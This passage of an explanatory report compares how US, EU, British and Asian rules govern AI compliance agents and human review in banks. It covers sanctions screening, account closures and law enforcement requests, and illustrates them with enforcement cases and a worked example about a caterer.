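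The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, published principles for AI in financial crime compliance in 2022. Under these principles, banks should have a legitimate purpose for the technology, use it proportionately, understand how it works, remain accountable for it and be open about it. The group considers banks responsible for decisions that rely on AI, even when a vendor built the system. The principles are voluntary and predate the current AI compliance agents. A bank that has a person approve every case can meet them, but so can a well-run bank that has people check only a sample.

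### One closed alert in four places

Suppose the caterer has an account in each of these places. An agent attributes her cash deposits to the wedding season and closes the alert, and nobody reviews it.

| Place | Does an AI-specific rule forbid it? | What a supervisor would probably examine |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Not the AI Act, unless the agent also assesses people's credit | Whether the bank's monitoring works |
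| Britain | No, because the FCA relies on its general rules | Whether the controls work, and which senior manager is responsible |
| Hong Kong | No, and the HKMA accepts AI in place of manual first assessments | Testing, retraining and results |
| Singapore | No, but the guidelines expect human oversight suited to the risk | From 2027, the risk assessment, and from 2028, the controls |

A bank would be unlikely to get into trouble anywhere for a single correct closure. It would have the strongest support in Hong Kong, where it could point to the HKMA's annex. In Singapore it would eventually need the most paperwork, and it would be hard to reconcile an agent that nobody ever checked with the guidelines. In the EU and Britain, the bank would have to work out for itself how general rules about controls apply to an agent.

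But if the agent had made the same mistake 400 times, supervisors in all four places could treat the closures as evidence that the bank's monitoring had failed, and they would be unlikely to excuse the bank just because a vendor had supplied the agent. Sampling might catch the mistake first, but the HKMA's 2024 circular and annex set no sampling rate, so a Hong Kong bank has to choose one and be ready to justify it.

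The HKMA may also know what the bank promised. If the plan the board signed in 2025 said investigators would look at every alert, and the agent now closes most of them, the bank should expect to explain the change when the HKMA next asks for an update.

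## Who confirms a true sanctions match, and what must follow?

Supervisors are unlikely to punish a bank for wrongly closing one money-laundering alert, but wrongly clearing one sanctions hit is more serious because the payment that then goes through can itself break the law. The bank also has to decide without official confirmation. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the US Treasury office that runs American sanctions, used to tell banks to phone its hotline when a payment looked like a match. In guidance updated in September 2026, OFAC says it doesn't confirm matches or false positives, and encourages organisations to make their own risk-based decisions.

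OFAC gave people a more definite role in its 2015 advice, *I just received an interdiction "alert." What do I do?*, than in its 2026 guidance. In 2015 it warned that software flags payments with no connection to its targets, and said that this was "where human intervention becomes critical". It recommended that banks talk to OFAC before blocking anything unless they had an exact match or other information that the hit was real. In the 2026 guidance, OFAC still assumes that employees review hits, since it suggests consulting a supervisor about unclear ones. But it doesn't say that a person must confirm a match, so a bank that reserves this decision for people is doing more than OFAC asks.

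### How a bank resolves a hit

Screening software scores how similar two names are, and the bank sets the minimum score for a hit. OFAC's online tool, *Sanctions List Search*, has a slider for this score but no recommended setting. A lower setting catches more misspelled names but also flags more innocent people.

The reviewer first finds out which list produced the hit. Many tools also search the FBI's Most Wanted list or the software vendor's own lists, and a match there is not a sanctions match. If the name is on one of OFAC's lists, the reviewer compares the full entry with everything the bank knows. For a person, this includes aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, passport number and address. For a company, it includes the registration number and location. A shared address proves little by itself, because many businesses can be registered at one office.

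If very little matches and the reviewer can reasonably conclude that the hit is false, the payment can go ahead. If several details match and nothing rules the person out, the bank should follow its procedures for likely matches, which usually means passing the hit to a sanctions specialist. OFAC suggests involving a supervisor or the compliance department earlier when the hit concerns a sanctioned country or a company's owners, because comparing names can't resolve those hits.

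Some sanctions list entries contain too little identifying information for effective screening. In July 2026 OFAC removed 84 people and organisations from its main list, including targets from more than 20 years ago whose entries had this problem, according to Willkie (2026), a law firm's news service.

### A common name and a missing date of birth

Suppose the caterer wires $1,500 to Mehmet Yilmaz, a man in Istanbul who will install her ovens, and a sanctions list has an entry with the same name. The name is very common in Turkey.

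| Detail | List entry | Payment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mehmet Yilmaz | Mehmet Yilmaz | Exact match |
| Date of birth | 4 March 1971 | Missing | Unknown |
| Nationality | Turkish | Missing | Unknown |
| Address | Gaziantep | Istanbul | Different city |
| Passport | Number given | Missing | Unknown |

A matching name is very weak evidence that the installer is the listed man, even if the software gives the hit its highest score. Suppose 50,000 other men share the name, and the caterer is equally likely to be paying any man who has it. The chance that she is paying the listed man is then about one in 50,000. If he and the installer were both born in 1971, as were about one in 50 of the others, the chance rises to about one in 1,000. If their full dates of birth match, only two or three other men fit, and the chance is about one in four.

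The reviewer should hold the payment and ask the caterer, or the installer's bank, for the installer's date of birth and a copy of his passport. A common name and a different city aren't enough to clear the hit, because people move and the missing details could settle the question. If he was born in 1988, the reviewer can clear the hit and record why. If he was born on 4 March 1971, a specialist should take over, even though he is still probably innocent. OFAC gives a matching name and date of birth as an example of a hit that needs this step.

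### Blocking, rejecting and reporting

A true match doesn't always lead to blocking. The specialist also has to check whether the law exempts the payment or OFAC has licensed it. A general licence covers a type of transaction, such as payments for the official work of foreign embassies in Cuba. A specific licence covers one applicant, who has to apply for it. Specific licences can be hard to get, and OFAC now presumes it will refuse Iran-related applications, except in cases such as a risk to someone's life.

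| Finding | What a US bank does |
|---|---|
| A blocked person has an interest in the money, and no licence or exemption applies | Blocks it, by freezing it in a separate account that earns interest |
| Sanctions prohibit the payment, but no blocked person has an interest in it | Rejects it |
| There is no true match, or a licence or exemption applies | Processes it |

A true match may be with the payee's bank rather than the payee. Mondaq's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2026) reports that OFAC sanctioned the Turkish bank Golden Global in September 2026, so a payment to an honest oven seller with an account there could cause a true match.

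A bank that blocks or rejects a payment must report it to OFAC within 10 business days, under part 501 of the Treasury's sanctions regulations. If the caterer's bank blocked her payment on Tuesday 1 December 2026, the report would be due on 15 December. If the bank still held the money on 30 June 2027, it would also have to include the payment in an annual report of blocked property by 30 September. OFAC expects the bank to keep a record of how it investigated the hit and what information it relied on, though US banks don't have to keep such a record when they decide not to file a SAR. Since 2025, banks have had to keep certain sanctions records for 10 years instead of five, according to Willkie's *OFAC amends Reporting, Procedures and Penalties Regulations* (2025).

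British law forbids banks from dealing with a listed person's funds or making funds available to them, so in practice the bank freezes the account. *Sanctions compliance in practice* (2026), from the British Treasury's Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI), tells firms to report suspected breaches "as soon as practicable", even if they don't yet have all the facts. EU sanctions also require banks to freeze listed people's funds, and banks report to the authority in their own member state.

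### Why a reasonable mistake can still be a violation

The duty to file a SAR depends on suspicion, so two investigators can disagree about whether to file. Sanctions law has no such threshold. Whether the payee is a blocked person is a matter of fact, and if he is, the bank may have broken the law by paying him, however carefully it checked.

US sanctions law imposes strict civil liability, so a bank can face a civil penalty even if it didn't know about the violation. A criminal conviction under the main sanctions statute requires wilful conduct, according to Friling Law's *OFAC Enforcement* (2026), which describes both rules. Mondaq's *OFAC Creates Unified Sanctions Penalties Regulations* puts the maximum civil penalty under that statute at $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For the caterer's $26,000 wire to Turkey, the maximum would be $377,700, more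 than 14 times the amount she sent.

Most penalties are far below the maximum, because OFAC considers the bank's conduct and halves the base penalty if the bank reports itself. A careful human review therefore helps the bank mainly as a reason for a smaller penalty. OFAC may have softened this slightly in its September guidance, which allows organisations to proceed once they have reasonably determined that a match is not valid, but it did not promise to forgive those that turn out to be wrong.

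Strict liability gives a bank a reason to block when in doubt, which harms the customer if the match is false. Unlike a SAR, a confirmed match cuts her off from her money the same day, perhaps only because her installer shares a name with a sanctioned person.

### Owners who are not on any list

Under OFAC's 50 Percent Rule, a company is blocked if blocked people together own half of it or more, even if the company itself isn't on a sanctions list. If one blocked person owned 30% of the oven seller and another owned 25%, the company would be blocked, but a search for its name would find nothing.

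Under OFAC's *Featured FAQs*, shares held through a company count in full if blocked people own half or more of that company. Suppose a blocked man owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 50% of the oven seller. The holding company's whole 50% counts, so the oven seller is blocked, even though multiplying the two stakes gives only 30%. If he owned only 40% of the holding company, none of its stake in the oven seller would count.

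An agent can calculate how much of a company sanctioned people own if the ownership records are right. But sanctioned people have good reason to hide their stakes by putting shares in the names of relatives or trusts. Mondaq's *The 50% Rule Is Dead; Long Live The 50% Rule* reports that in March 2026 OFAC told companies to look "beyond legal formalities to underlying practical and economic realities". The article gives the example of GVA Capital, a San Francisco venture capital firm that managed investments for the Russian oligarch Suleiman Kerimov after OFAC had listed him. GVA had a legal opinion that the investing entity was not blocked, because blocked people owned less than half of it. OFAC fined GVA $215,988,868 in 2025 anyway, partly because its senior managers had dealt with Kerimov personally and knew that he still had an interest.

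No shareholder database would have contained that fact. The managers knew more than any screening tool could have found, so the firm's problem was not a lack of human involvement.

### Starling's missing names

The FCA fined Starling £28,959,426 in 2024, partly for opening more than 54,000 accounts for high-risk customers after the bank had agreed not to, and partly for its sanctions screening. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a wrong setting had since 2017 limited the screening of individual customers to listed people with British citizenship or residence. They made up 39 of the 3,088 people and organisations on the list, or about 1%.

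Between July 2022 and January 2023, Starling's screening system produced no sanctions alerts for individual customers. That should have caused concern at a bank with more than three million customers, but Starling kept no figures on alert volumes. When it corrected the setting and rescreened 3.5 million customers, it got about 48,000 alerts. At least one person on a sanctions list had opened an account.

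Even the best reviewers would have had no hits to review at Starling. Reviewers can correct the software's false alarms, but they can't correct its omissions unless someone also tests the system with names it should flag. Starling had no formal method for doing this.

A similar failure occurred in the United States. Orrick (2020), a law firm's news service, describes a bank whose software sent a payment for manual review only if it exactly matched a sanctioned party. The software also lacked the identifier code of one sanctioned bank. As a result, 61 payments to accounts at that bank went through without review, and the sending bank paid $425,600 to settle.

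### A reviewer who found the right person

On 6 February 2023, a person on Britain's Russia sanctions list opened an account at Halifax, part of Bank of Scotland. The passport spelled the first name and surname slightly differently from the list and left out the middle name. Such differences are common when Russian names are written in English, but the sanctions software missed them.

A different check flagged the customer the next day. Lloyds Banking Group, which owns Bank of Scotland, also screened for politically exposed persons, people whose public roles make corruption a greater risk. The commercial list it used for this included the passport spelling of the customer's name. A reviewer opened the case on 20 February, searched the press and correctly found that the customer had been sanctioned. The reviewer then concluded that both Britain and the EU had since removed the person from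 their lists, when only the EU had.

The bank's instructions didn't explicitly tell staff to send every possible sanctions connection to the sanctions team, and the account stayed open until 24 February. OFSI's *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026) records 24 payments in breach, totalling £77,383.39. Of the £76,000 paid into the account, £75,000 arrived between 20 and 24 February, when the bank already had the information it needed.

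The software's mistake let the customer in, but most of the money arrived after the human reviewer's mistake. The reviewer had correctly identified the person, which was the difficult part, but then got a fact wrong that anyone could have checked against the British list in a minute. An agent might well do better, since it can look up the current list every time. The failure also shows that confirming a match requires the reviewer to establish both the person's identity and that the sanctions still apply.

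OFSI could fine the bank without proving that it knew anything, because British civil penalties for sanctions breaches are now also based on strict liability. OFSI instead treated what the bank could have known from 20 February as an aggravating factor. The fine was £160,000, half of what it would have been if Lloyds had not reported the breach promptly. OFSI has since reduced the largest discount for disclosure and co-operation to 30%, which would have made the fine at least £224,000. OFSI concludes that "Automation is not a safety net", although the second line of defence in this case was a person, who also failed.

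### Staff who dismissed correct alerts

In February 2016, a woman whom OFAC had listed in 2013 opened two accounts at TD Bank near Miami. According to Willkie (2021), the bank's software correctly flagged her, but reviewers repeatedly dismissed the alerts until February 2020, by which time the bank had processed more than $35,000 for her. The bank reported itself and paid $9,766.39.

Law firms' summaries differ on how obvious the match was. JD Supra reports that her first name, surname and date of birth all matched the list. Shearman says an employee dismissed the first alert because the name, date of birth and location did not all match. If so, the reviewer cleared her because of one imperfect detail, even though two strong matches should have sent the case to a specialist.

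After TD blocked the accounts, its fraud unit, which didn't know why they were closed, credited one of them and so reopened it (Orrick, 2022). TD corrected this within days and later gave its reviewers an explicit sequence for judging and escalating alerts. A sign-off from the sanctions team has little effect if other departments can undo it through their own systems without seeing the reason.

When Emigrant Bank upgraded its screening software in 2019, an account with an Iranian country code produced an alert. Employees overrode it because guidance from 2016 wrongly told them they could, according to Willkie (2023), and Emigrant later settled for about $31,000. Having an agent make this decision would not have helped if the bank had given it the same guidance.

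Bank of America's October 2026 settlement, in which it agreed to pay $11,662,930 over 475 apparent violations, involved several of these problems. Legal 500's *U.S. Government Continues To Signal Sanctions Enforcement As A Priority* (2026) lists payments through blocked banks, badly prioritised alerts, late watchlist updates and human errors over blocked people's accounts. Poor prioritisation matters because a true match left waiting in a queue can do as much damage as one a reviewer clears by mistake.

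We can't tell from these cases whether people or software make more mistakes, because they are all failures that somebody discovered. They also include only one kind of error, because a bank that freezes an innocent customer's money for a month is unlikely to appear in an enforcement notice.

### Ten seconds to decide

The payment system allows an ordinary wire to wait in a queue while a reviewer asks for a date of birth. The bank has not yet blocked or rejected the wire, so OFAC's reporting deadline of 10 business days has not started to run.

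Instant payments leave almost no time for human review. In the EU, an instant transfer in euros must arrive within 10 seconds, day or night. In a later review of its old payments, Starling screened 3,988,143, including international ones, and got 795,712 alerts, or about one for every five payments. At that rate, a bank with 10,000 such payments a day would have about 2,000 alerts. At three minutes each, reviewers would need 100 hours a day, and every review would still miss the 10-second limit. An agent that closes false positives could remove most of that work, though the one Starling now uses for money-laundering alerts takes up to 17 seconds.

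The EU's 2024 instant payments regulation largely avoids the problem by having banks check their own customers against the EU's lists at least once a day, instead of checking both parties during each transfer. Reviewers can then resolve a hit before the customer's next payment. But every bank has to rely on the others' screening. If Starling had been an EU bank under this system before 2023, banks sending money to its customers would have relied on screening that checked for 39 names and ran once a fortnight.

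Where a bank does screen each instant payment, it has three imperfect choices when a hit appears. Suppose the oven installer has moved to Ohio and the caterer sends him $1,500 by instant transfer:

- The bank can release the money, and is liable if he is the listed man.
- It can reject the payment, which seems cautious. But if he is the listed man, US law requires the bank to freeze the money, not leave it with the caterer.
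- It can hold the payment, if the system permits. Some instant systems let the receiving bank accept a payment and delay crediting it while staff check.

A faster reviewer would still face this difficulty. An agent can compare the installer with the list entry in well under 10 seconds, but it can't learn his date of birth until somebody replies to a message asking for it.

The bank must also decide what happens when no answer comes in time. Mondaq's *Financial Institution Settles OFAC Charges for Violations of Weapons of Mass Destruction* describes a card company whose screening system apparently timed out after a foreign bank submitted several requests for the same customer. The company then issued a prepaid card to a sanctioned person. In the caterer's case, a time-out should put the payment on hold while a reviewer waits for a copy of the installer's passport.

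## Must a person review the decision to close a customer's account?

Closing a customer's account can stop her from paying anyone, which is more serious than delaying one payment. Whether a person must review that decision depends on where she banks. No US federal rule requires a review. In the EU, data protection law already restricts account closures decided by software alone, and from July 2027 anti-money-laundering law will require "meaningful human intervention". Britain relaxed its rules in February 2026 and now lets software decide, provided that the customer can have a person review the decision afterwards.

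### How a bank reaches an exit decision

A bank usually considers closing a customer's account because it has reported her several times, her risk score has risen above its risk appetite (the amount of risk its directors have agreed to accept), or she hasn't answered its questions.

An investigator or an agent then assembles a file with the earlier reports, the account history and whatever the customer has told the bank. The manager who looks after the account may argue for keeping it. A committee or a senior officer makes the decision, often with advice from the bank's lawyers. Besides closing the account or doing nothing, they can restrict it or set conditions. The caterer's bank, for example, could stop her foreign wires, limit her cash deposits, or give her a month to produce an invoice for the ovens.

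A score can't show which of these is right. The caterer might score 87 out of 100 because she is hiding something, or because most cash businesses with foreign suppliers score high. If the bank has no reply from her, she may have ignored its questions, or she may have answered them at her branch and nobody there passed the answer on.

### Why a SAR does not oblige the bank to close the account

US law requires banks to report suspicious activity, but not to close the accounts of the customers they report. The FFIEC expects a bank to have procedures for considering a closure, but the bank decides by its own standards.

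It makes sense not to close an account after every suspicious activity report, because a report records an unproven suspicion. Many reports are about the same customers, but if every report led to a closure, many innocent people would still lose their accounts.

Closing an account can also help a launderer. She will move her money to another bank that doesn't know her history, and the police may lose track of the money, so they sometimes ask the first bank to keep the account open (a keep-open request). In Britain, a bank that suspects the balance came from crime normally can't return it to the customer without the authorities' consent, as in the K Ltd case.

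Banks still have a strong reason to close accounts after a few SARs. If the caterer turns out to be a launderer, the bank's SARs will show how long it kept her as a customer while suspecting her. But if three SARs all describe the same unexplained cash, the bank knows little more after the third than after the first. An agent that adds points to a score for every SAR would treat the caterer as steadily more dangerous even if she had done nothing new.

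### The EU's requirement for a person

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024) is its new anti-money-laundering law, and most of it applies from 10 July 2027. The text of the relevant part, the European Union's *Article 76 Processing of personal data* (2024), lets banks make decisions with automated processes and AI systems. Paragraph 5 sets these conditions:

- The system may use only data that the bank obtained under the regulation's chapter on checking customers.
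- Any decision to accept, refuse or drop a customer needs "meaningful human intervention to ensure the accuracy and appropriateness" of the decision.
- The customer can obtain an explanation and challenge the decision, except in relation to a SAR.

A person must also intervene when the bank carries out or refuses a one-off transaction, or changes how thoroughly it checks a customer. Article 76(5) would therefore require a person's involvement if an agent put the caterer under closer scrutiny because of her deposits. EU lawmakers did not include closing an alert or filing a SAR among the decisions that need a person, although banks have mostly reserved SAR filing for people.

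Article 76 doesn't define "meaningful", but it probably requires that someone be able to stop a wrongful closure before it happens. A bank might argue that it complies if its agent closes the account and a person reconsiders when the customer objects. The EU's general data protection law, the GDPR, gives that argument some support, because it uses "human intervention" for something customers can request after an automated decision. But Article 76(5) already gives the customer a separate right to challenge the decision, so the requirement for a person would add little if it meant the same thing.

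The exception for SARs could also cause disputes. On a narrow reading, the bank must explain why it closed the caterer's account but needn't mention any SAR. On a broad reading, the bank can withhold the explanation whenever a SAR led to the closure. Since many closures follow SARs, the broad reading would deny an explanation to the customers who most need one.

### When the score is already the decision

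Until July 2027 the main EU rule is Article 22 of the GDPR. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if that decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Closing an account ends a contract, so it should qualify. The GDPR protects people, not companies, so the caterer would have a stronger case if she traded under her own name.

Banks can decide to close an account without human review in limited circumstances, such as when the customer consents. They must then let the customer contest the decision, give their view and ask for a person to intervene, as Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* explains.

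In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice weakened many banks' assumption that Article 22 didn't apply to them because an employee always approved the result. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank employee had made the final decision to refuse someone a loan after the bank received a poor score from SCHUFA.

The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on the score to establish, implement or terminate a contract. According to CIPL (2024), a data policy think tank, the court read "decision" broadly and counted SCHUFA's score as one because it was closely connected to the lender's refusal. SCHUFA was also better placed than the lender to explain how the score worked.

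The word "terminate" makes the ruling relevant to account closures. Suppose a software vendor's agent gives the caterer her score of 87, and her bank closes nearly every account that scores above 80. Under the court's reasoning, the vendor may have made the decision when its software produced the score, and she might be entitled to an explanation from the vendor. If the bank runs the agent itself, no second company is involved and the ruling doesn't directly cover the case. But it would be strange if a bank could avoid Article 22 by calculating the score itself.

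Lawyers are unsure how much reliance on a score counts as drawing strongly on it. An article on Mondaq raises the question but finds no fixed threshold in the judgment. Law360's article suggests that a bank may no longer be able to rely on a reviewer who typically follows the score. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* offers a more practical test. The reviewer must have the power to examine the result on its merits and change it, and must use that power. A junior employee who can only send an exit letter fails this test however long she spends on the file, and so does a senior officer who could refuse the closure but never examines the case.

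Regulators have begun to impose large fines over automated decisions, though the clearest example comes from outside banking. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million, according to *A computer cut off their income*, a summary by the compliance training company VinciWorks. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers it suspected of fraud and permanently deactivated some with low ratings, without meaningful human intervention. The fraud cases resemble a bank's software freezing an account. They also suggest that a bank can't avoid the need for human review by calling a freeze temporary, because a driver without an account has no income in the meantime.

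Hamburg's data protection regulator fined a company €492,000 after algorithms rejected applicants without human oversight and the company couldn't adequately tell them why, according to Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information’s €492,000 Fine* (2025). A bank whose reviewers approve account closures without understanding the reasons could also struggle to answer a customer who asks why.

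### Britain lets the agent decide

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect. The change took effect on 5 February 2026 and doesn't apply to earlier decisions. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards.

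Under those safeguards, which the British government lists in *Data Use and Access Act 2025 data protection and privacy changes*, a bank must tell the customer about the decision and let her challenge it, put her case and have a person intervene. A British bank can therefore let an agent close the caterer's account at night, as long as a person will reconsider the decision if she complains. An EU bank that did this after July 2027 would probably break the law.

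Allowing a review afterwards costs banks less, since only some customers will ask for one. But the customer has to know that she can object, and she may already have missed a payroll by the time a person agrees with her. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement, and the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, began consulting on new guidance in March 2026.

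Separate British rules cover how a bank must end a customer's contract, whoever makes the decision. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025), banks must now give 90 days' notice instead of two months. They must also give reasons detailed and specific enough for the customer to understand the decision, and tell her about any right to complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms.

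The new rules give customers only about a month more. If a bank gave notice on 1 December 2026, it could close the account on 1 March 2027 instead of 1 February. The rules also apply only to open-ended contracts signed on or after 28 April 2026, so customers with older contracts have less protection. Firms can agree with corporate customers that the new requirements don't apply, according to the law firm TLT.

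The requirement to give reasons is harder for an agent to meet. "Your risk score exceeded our appetite" wouldn't help the caterer understand what she had done, whereas "we could not establish why you paid a company in Turkey" would. The regulations contain exceptions, and a bank that suspects a customer of a crime may well try to use one. HSBC told Jayesh Shah only that it was complying with its legal obligations, and banks will still want to send letters like that.

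### The American dispute over debanking

The US debate has focused more on why banks close accounts than on who decides. In August 2025 President Trump issued an executive order, *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans*, against what it called politicized or unlawful debanking. According to Legal 500's *OCC Releases Report On Large Bank "Debanking Activities"* (2026), the order defined this as restricting someone's access to banking because of their political or religious beliefs, or because of lawful business activities that the bank disfavours for political reasons. It told each federal banking regulator to look for banks with such policies.

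The regulators have mostly responded by restricting themselves. In April 2026 the OCC and the FDIC issued a final rule that stops their examiners from criticising a bank over reputation risk, the risk that the public will think badly of the bank for reasons unrelated to its finances or operations. Even a spoken comment from an examiner can breach the rule. It took effect on 9 June, and the regulator of credit unions adopted a similar rule that month. Mondaq's *FDIC And OCC Issue Final Rule Prohibiting Use Of Reputation Risk* (2026) notes that the rule doesn't require banks to take or keep any particular business.

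The OCC reviewed the nine largest national banks and reported on 14 October 2026 that policies on reputation risk lacked clear standards and had disadvantaged customers because of their views or their lawful businesses. CBS News ran the story as *Top U.S. banks dropped customers over political and religious views, regulator says* (2026), but the National Law Review's *OCC Final Report on Debanking Focuses on Subjective Risk Practices* notes that the report was a supervisory review and didn't rule that anyone had broken the law. Also on 14 October, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau promised to "fully investigate" whether the banks had complied with federal consumer law, which it enforces.

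This dispute complicates the case for human review. European law treats human review as protection against careless automated decisions, but the OCC objected largely to unquantified judgments by people. It wanted objective criteria, which banks might take as an argument for using scores.

But a numerical score isn't necessarily objective. Some of the nine banks had given customers reputation scores or used grids to weigh negative news, and the OCC couldn't establish that these methods measured the risk effectively. Several banks had also replaced their bans on certain industries with a "heightened" risk label, and the OCC suspected that a customer's industry still weighed heavily in their decisions. An agent trained on such a bank's past exits could learn to rate gun shops or cryptocurrency firms as riskier without being told to, and a reviewer who saw only the final score wouldn't notice.

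### What banks can tell the customers they drop

Trew (2024) defended banks on behalf of their trade body, the American Bankers Association, in *Closing the book on account closures*, a reply to a series of New York Times stories about people who had lost their accounts with little explanation. She argued that no bank takes a closure lightly, that regulators' rules and law enforcement guide the decision, and that banks may be unable to give customers all the information they want.

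The best-known reason for telling customers little about a closure is that SARs are secret, but that secrecy is narrower than many banks seem to have thought. FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (September 2026) explains that a bank can't reveal that it has filed or may have filed a SAR, but it can discuss the transactions behind it, including their dates, amounts and parties. It can also tell a customer that a closure may be related to suspicious activity. The customer may guess that the bank filed a SAR, but according to FinCEN, disclosing the underlying facts alone doesn't legally count as revealing one.

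The caterer's bank could therefore write that it was closing her account because of repeated cash deposits just below $10,000 and a payment it couldn't explain. It could also ask her about both before deciding, and her answer might make the closure unnecessary.

FinCEN's statement created no new duty for banks. The National Law Review's *FinCEN Clarifies That Banks May Discuss Fraud and Account Closures* notes that the statement neither forces a bank to keep an account nor stops it from closing one over a genuine risk. Pratt (2026) argues in *Banks should be required to explain the reason for an account closure* that regulators should make explanations compulsory.

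Banks have some reasonable objections to sending detailed letters. A letter could show a real launderer which pattern gave her away, and an employee who chose the wrong words could reveal a SAR, which is illegal. But the OCC found that worries such as SAR secrecy "alone do not account for" how poorly the nine banks communicated, and that vague notices kept customers from correcting misunderstandings. This is a practical problem for the bank too, because the caterer can't send a missing invoice if nobody tells her the bank needs it.

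### How many accounts banks close, and whose

Trew describes involuntary closures as rare, but even a low rate affects many people in a country where about 95% of households have an account. The OCC reviewed nearly 100,000 complaints from 2020 to 2025, hundreds of individual decisions and some 420,000 pages of bank documents. It still couldn't quantify the full extent of debanking at the nine banks, partly because banks hadn't always kept detailed records of their reasons at the time.

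The complaints average about 1,850 per bank per year, but they are a poor guide to the number of closures. Some complaints were about other things, such as restrictions, and many people who lose an account never complain to a regulator.

Little evidence exists on how often banks reverse a closure when a customer complains. The OCC found that few of the nine banks had acknowledged past debanking decisions or compensated affected customers comprehensively. This suggests that reversals were uncommon in the cases that concerned it, but doesn't show how many of the original decisions were wrong.

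The OCC's evidence on who loses out is somewhat better. Banks restricted industries including firearms, tobacco, digital assets, coal and Arctic oil. Smaller businesses may have suffered most, because banks made exceptions for lucrative clients. However, the OCC was carrying out a presidential order to look for politicized closures, so it learned most about those. Its report is much less informative about closures for other reasons, such as a caterer's cash deposits.

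### An exit approved in one minute

Suppose the caterer trades under her own name. A compliance agent scores her at 87, above the bank's limit of 80, and recommends closing her account because of her cash deposits, the wire to Turkey and three earlier SARs. A reviewer with full authority to refuse reads the first paragraph and approves the closure within a minute. The file doesn't include the invoice for the ovens, which she gave her branch a week earlier.

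| Rule | Is the one-minute approval enough? |
|---|---|
| US federal law | Yes, unless the bank's own policy promises more. |
| US debanking rules | They don't address it. They limit what regulators may ask of banks. |
| GDPR Article 22, after SCHUFA | Probably not, because the score in effect decided the outcome. |
| EU Article 76(5), from July 2027 | Almost certainly not. |
| UK data protection law | It probably isn't meaningful involvement, but the bank may proceed with the safeguards. |
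| UK notice rules | The speed doesn't matter. If she signed her contract on or after 28 April 2026, the bank must give specific reasons and 90 days' notice. |

Under the GDPR, the reviewer had the power to change the result but didn't use it. Her bank could fairly reply that one quick approval proves nothing, because a minute might be enough to review the file of a customer just convicted of laundering money through the account. That reply is weaker if she approves every file in a minute.

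Article 76(5) is harder to satisfy because the person has to ensure that the decision is accurate and appropriate. The reviewer didn't check whether the file was complete, so she couldn't ensure that the decision was accurate. She also didn't consider whether limiting the caterer's wires would have been enough, which is part of judging whether closing the account was appropriate.

In Britain the caterer could show the bank her invoice and insist that a person look at it. But she would first have to learn that the decision was based on the payment to Turkey, so her ability to use her right to a review depends heavily on how well the bank explains its decision.

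The bank would gain very little from fast reviews. At the invented bank described earlier, 100 of the 100,000 customers launder money. Suppose 60 of the launderers score above the limit, along with only one in 1,000 of the other customers. That score is very accurate, but it picks out about 160 customers, of whom 100 are innocent. If reviewers approved all 160 closures in a minute each, the work would take less than three hours a year, and they would usually be wrong. Half an hour on each would take 80 hours, or about two working weeks, and would leave time to phone the branch and ask whether the caterer had sent anything in.

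## Why do people still handle requests from law enforcement?

Banks still have people handle law enforcement requests mainly because someone has to decide whether a request is genuine, how much it covers and, in some cases, whether to agree to it. Software already does much of the searching. Some requests leave the bank more choice than others.

| Request | What the bank has to do | Timing |
|---|---|---|
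| US grand jury subpoena | Hand over the records it lists | By the date on the subpoena |
| US national security letter | Give the FBI a customer's financial records | No fixed number of days in the statute |
| US section 314(a) request | Search for named suspects and report any match | Two weeks |
| US request for the documents behind a SAR | Hand them over without a court order | No deadline in FinCEN's guidance |
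| US keep-open request | Nothing, because it may refuse | Lasts up to six months, and the agency can renew it |
| UK production order | Hand over the material the judge lists | Usually seven days |
| UK account monitoring order | Supply details of the account's activity | For up to 90 days |
| UK account freezing order | Stop withdrawals and payments | For up to two years |
| UK request for consent | Ask before making a suspicious payment | Seven working days for an answer |

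The last of these goes the other way, from the bank to the National Crime Agency.

### Orders a bank has to obey

US prosecutors obtain bank records with subpoenas from a grand jury, a group of citizens who decide whether there is enough evidence to charge someone. A bank can ask a judge to cancel or narrow a subpoena that is "unreasonable or oppressive", but the U.S. Supreme Court held in *United States v. R. Enterprises* that courts should presume a subpoena is reasonable if it came through normal channels. If prosecutors asked for ten years of records on everyone who had ever paid the caterer's Turkish supplier, the bank's lawyer would probably phone them and try to agree on a shorter list before going to a judge.

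The bank also has to know whether it may tell the customer about a subpoena. *Prohibiting Banks from Notifying Customers of Grand Jury Subpoenas*, from an archived U.S. Department of Justice manual, says it may not when a court has ordered a delay or when the investigation is into crimes against a financial institution or its supervisor. The statute behind the second restriction also covers money laundering, so the caterer's bank could not warn her. Under *18 USC 1510*, a bank officer who reveals a subpoena in order to obstruct a court case can go to prison for up to five years.

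The FBI can use a national security letter to demand financial records for a terrorism or spying investigation without asking a judge. A senior FBI official must certify the purpose in writing. If the official also certifies that disclosure could cause harm, such as a danger to someone's life, the U.S. Code forbids the bank to tell anyone about the letter except its lawyers, the people it needs to comply, and anyone else the FBI permits. The bank must warn each of them about the secrecy rule, and the FBI can ask for the names of everyone except the lawyers. The bank can challenge the letter or the secrecy rule in court.

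This is a problem when a compliance agent can read everything the bank holds on a customer. If the letter is in the caterer's file, the agent might mention it in a case summary that a dozen employees read. The bank could store such letters where the agent can't see them, but then a person has to consider them when the agent recommends closing an alert.

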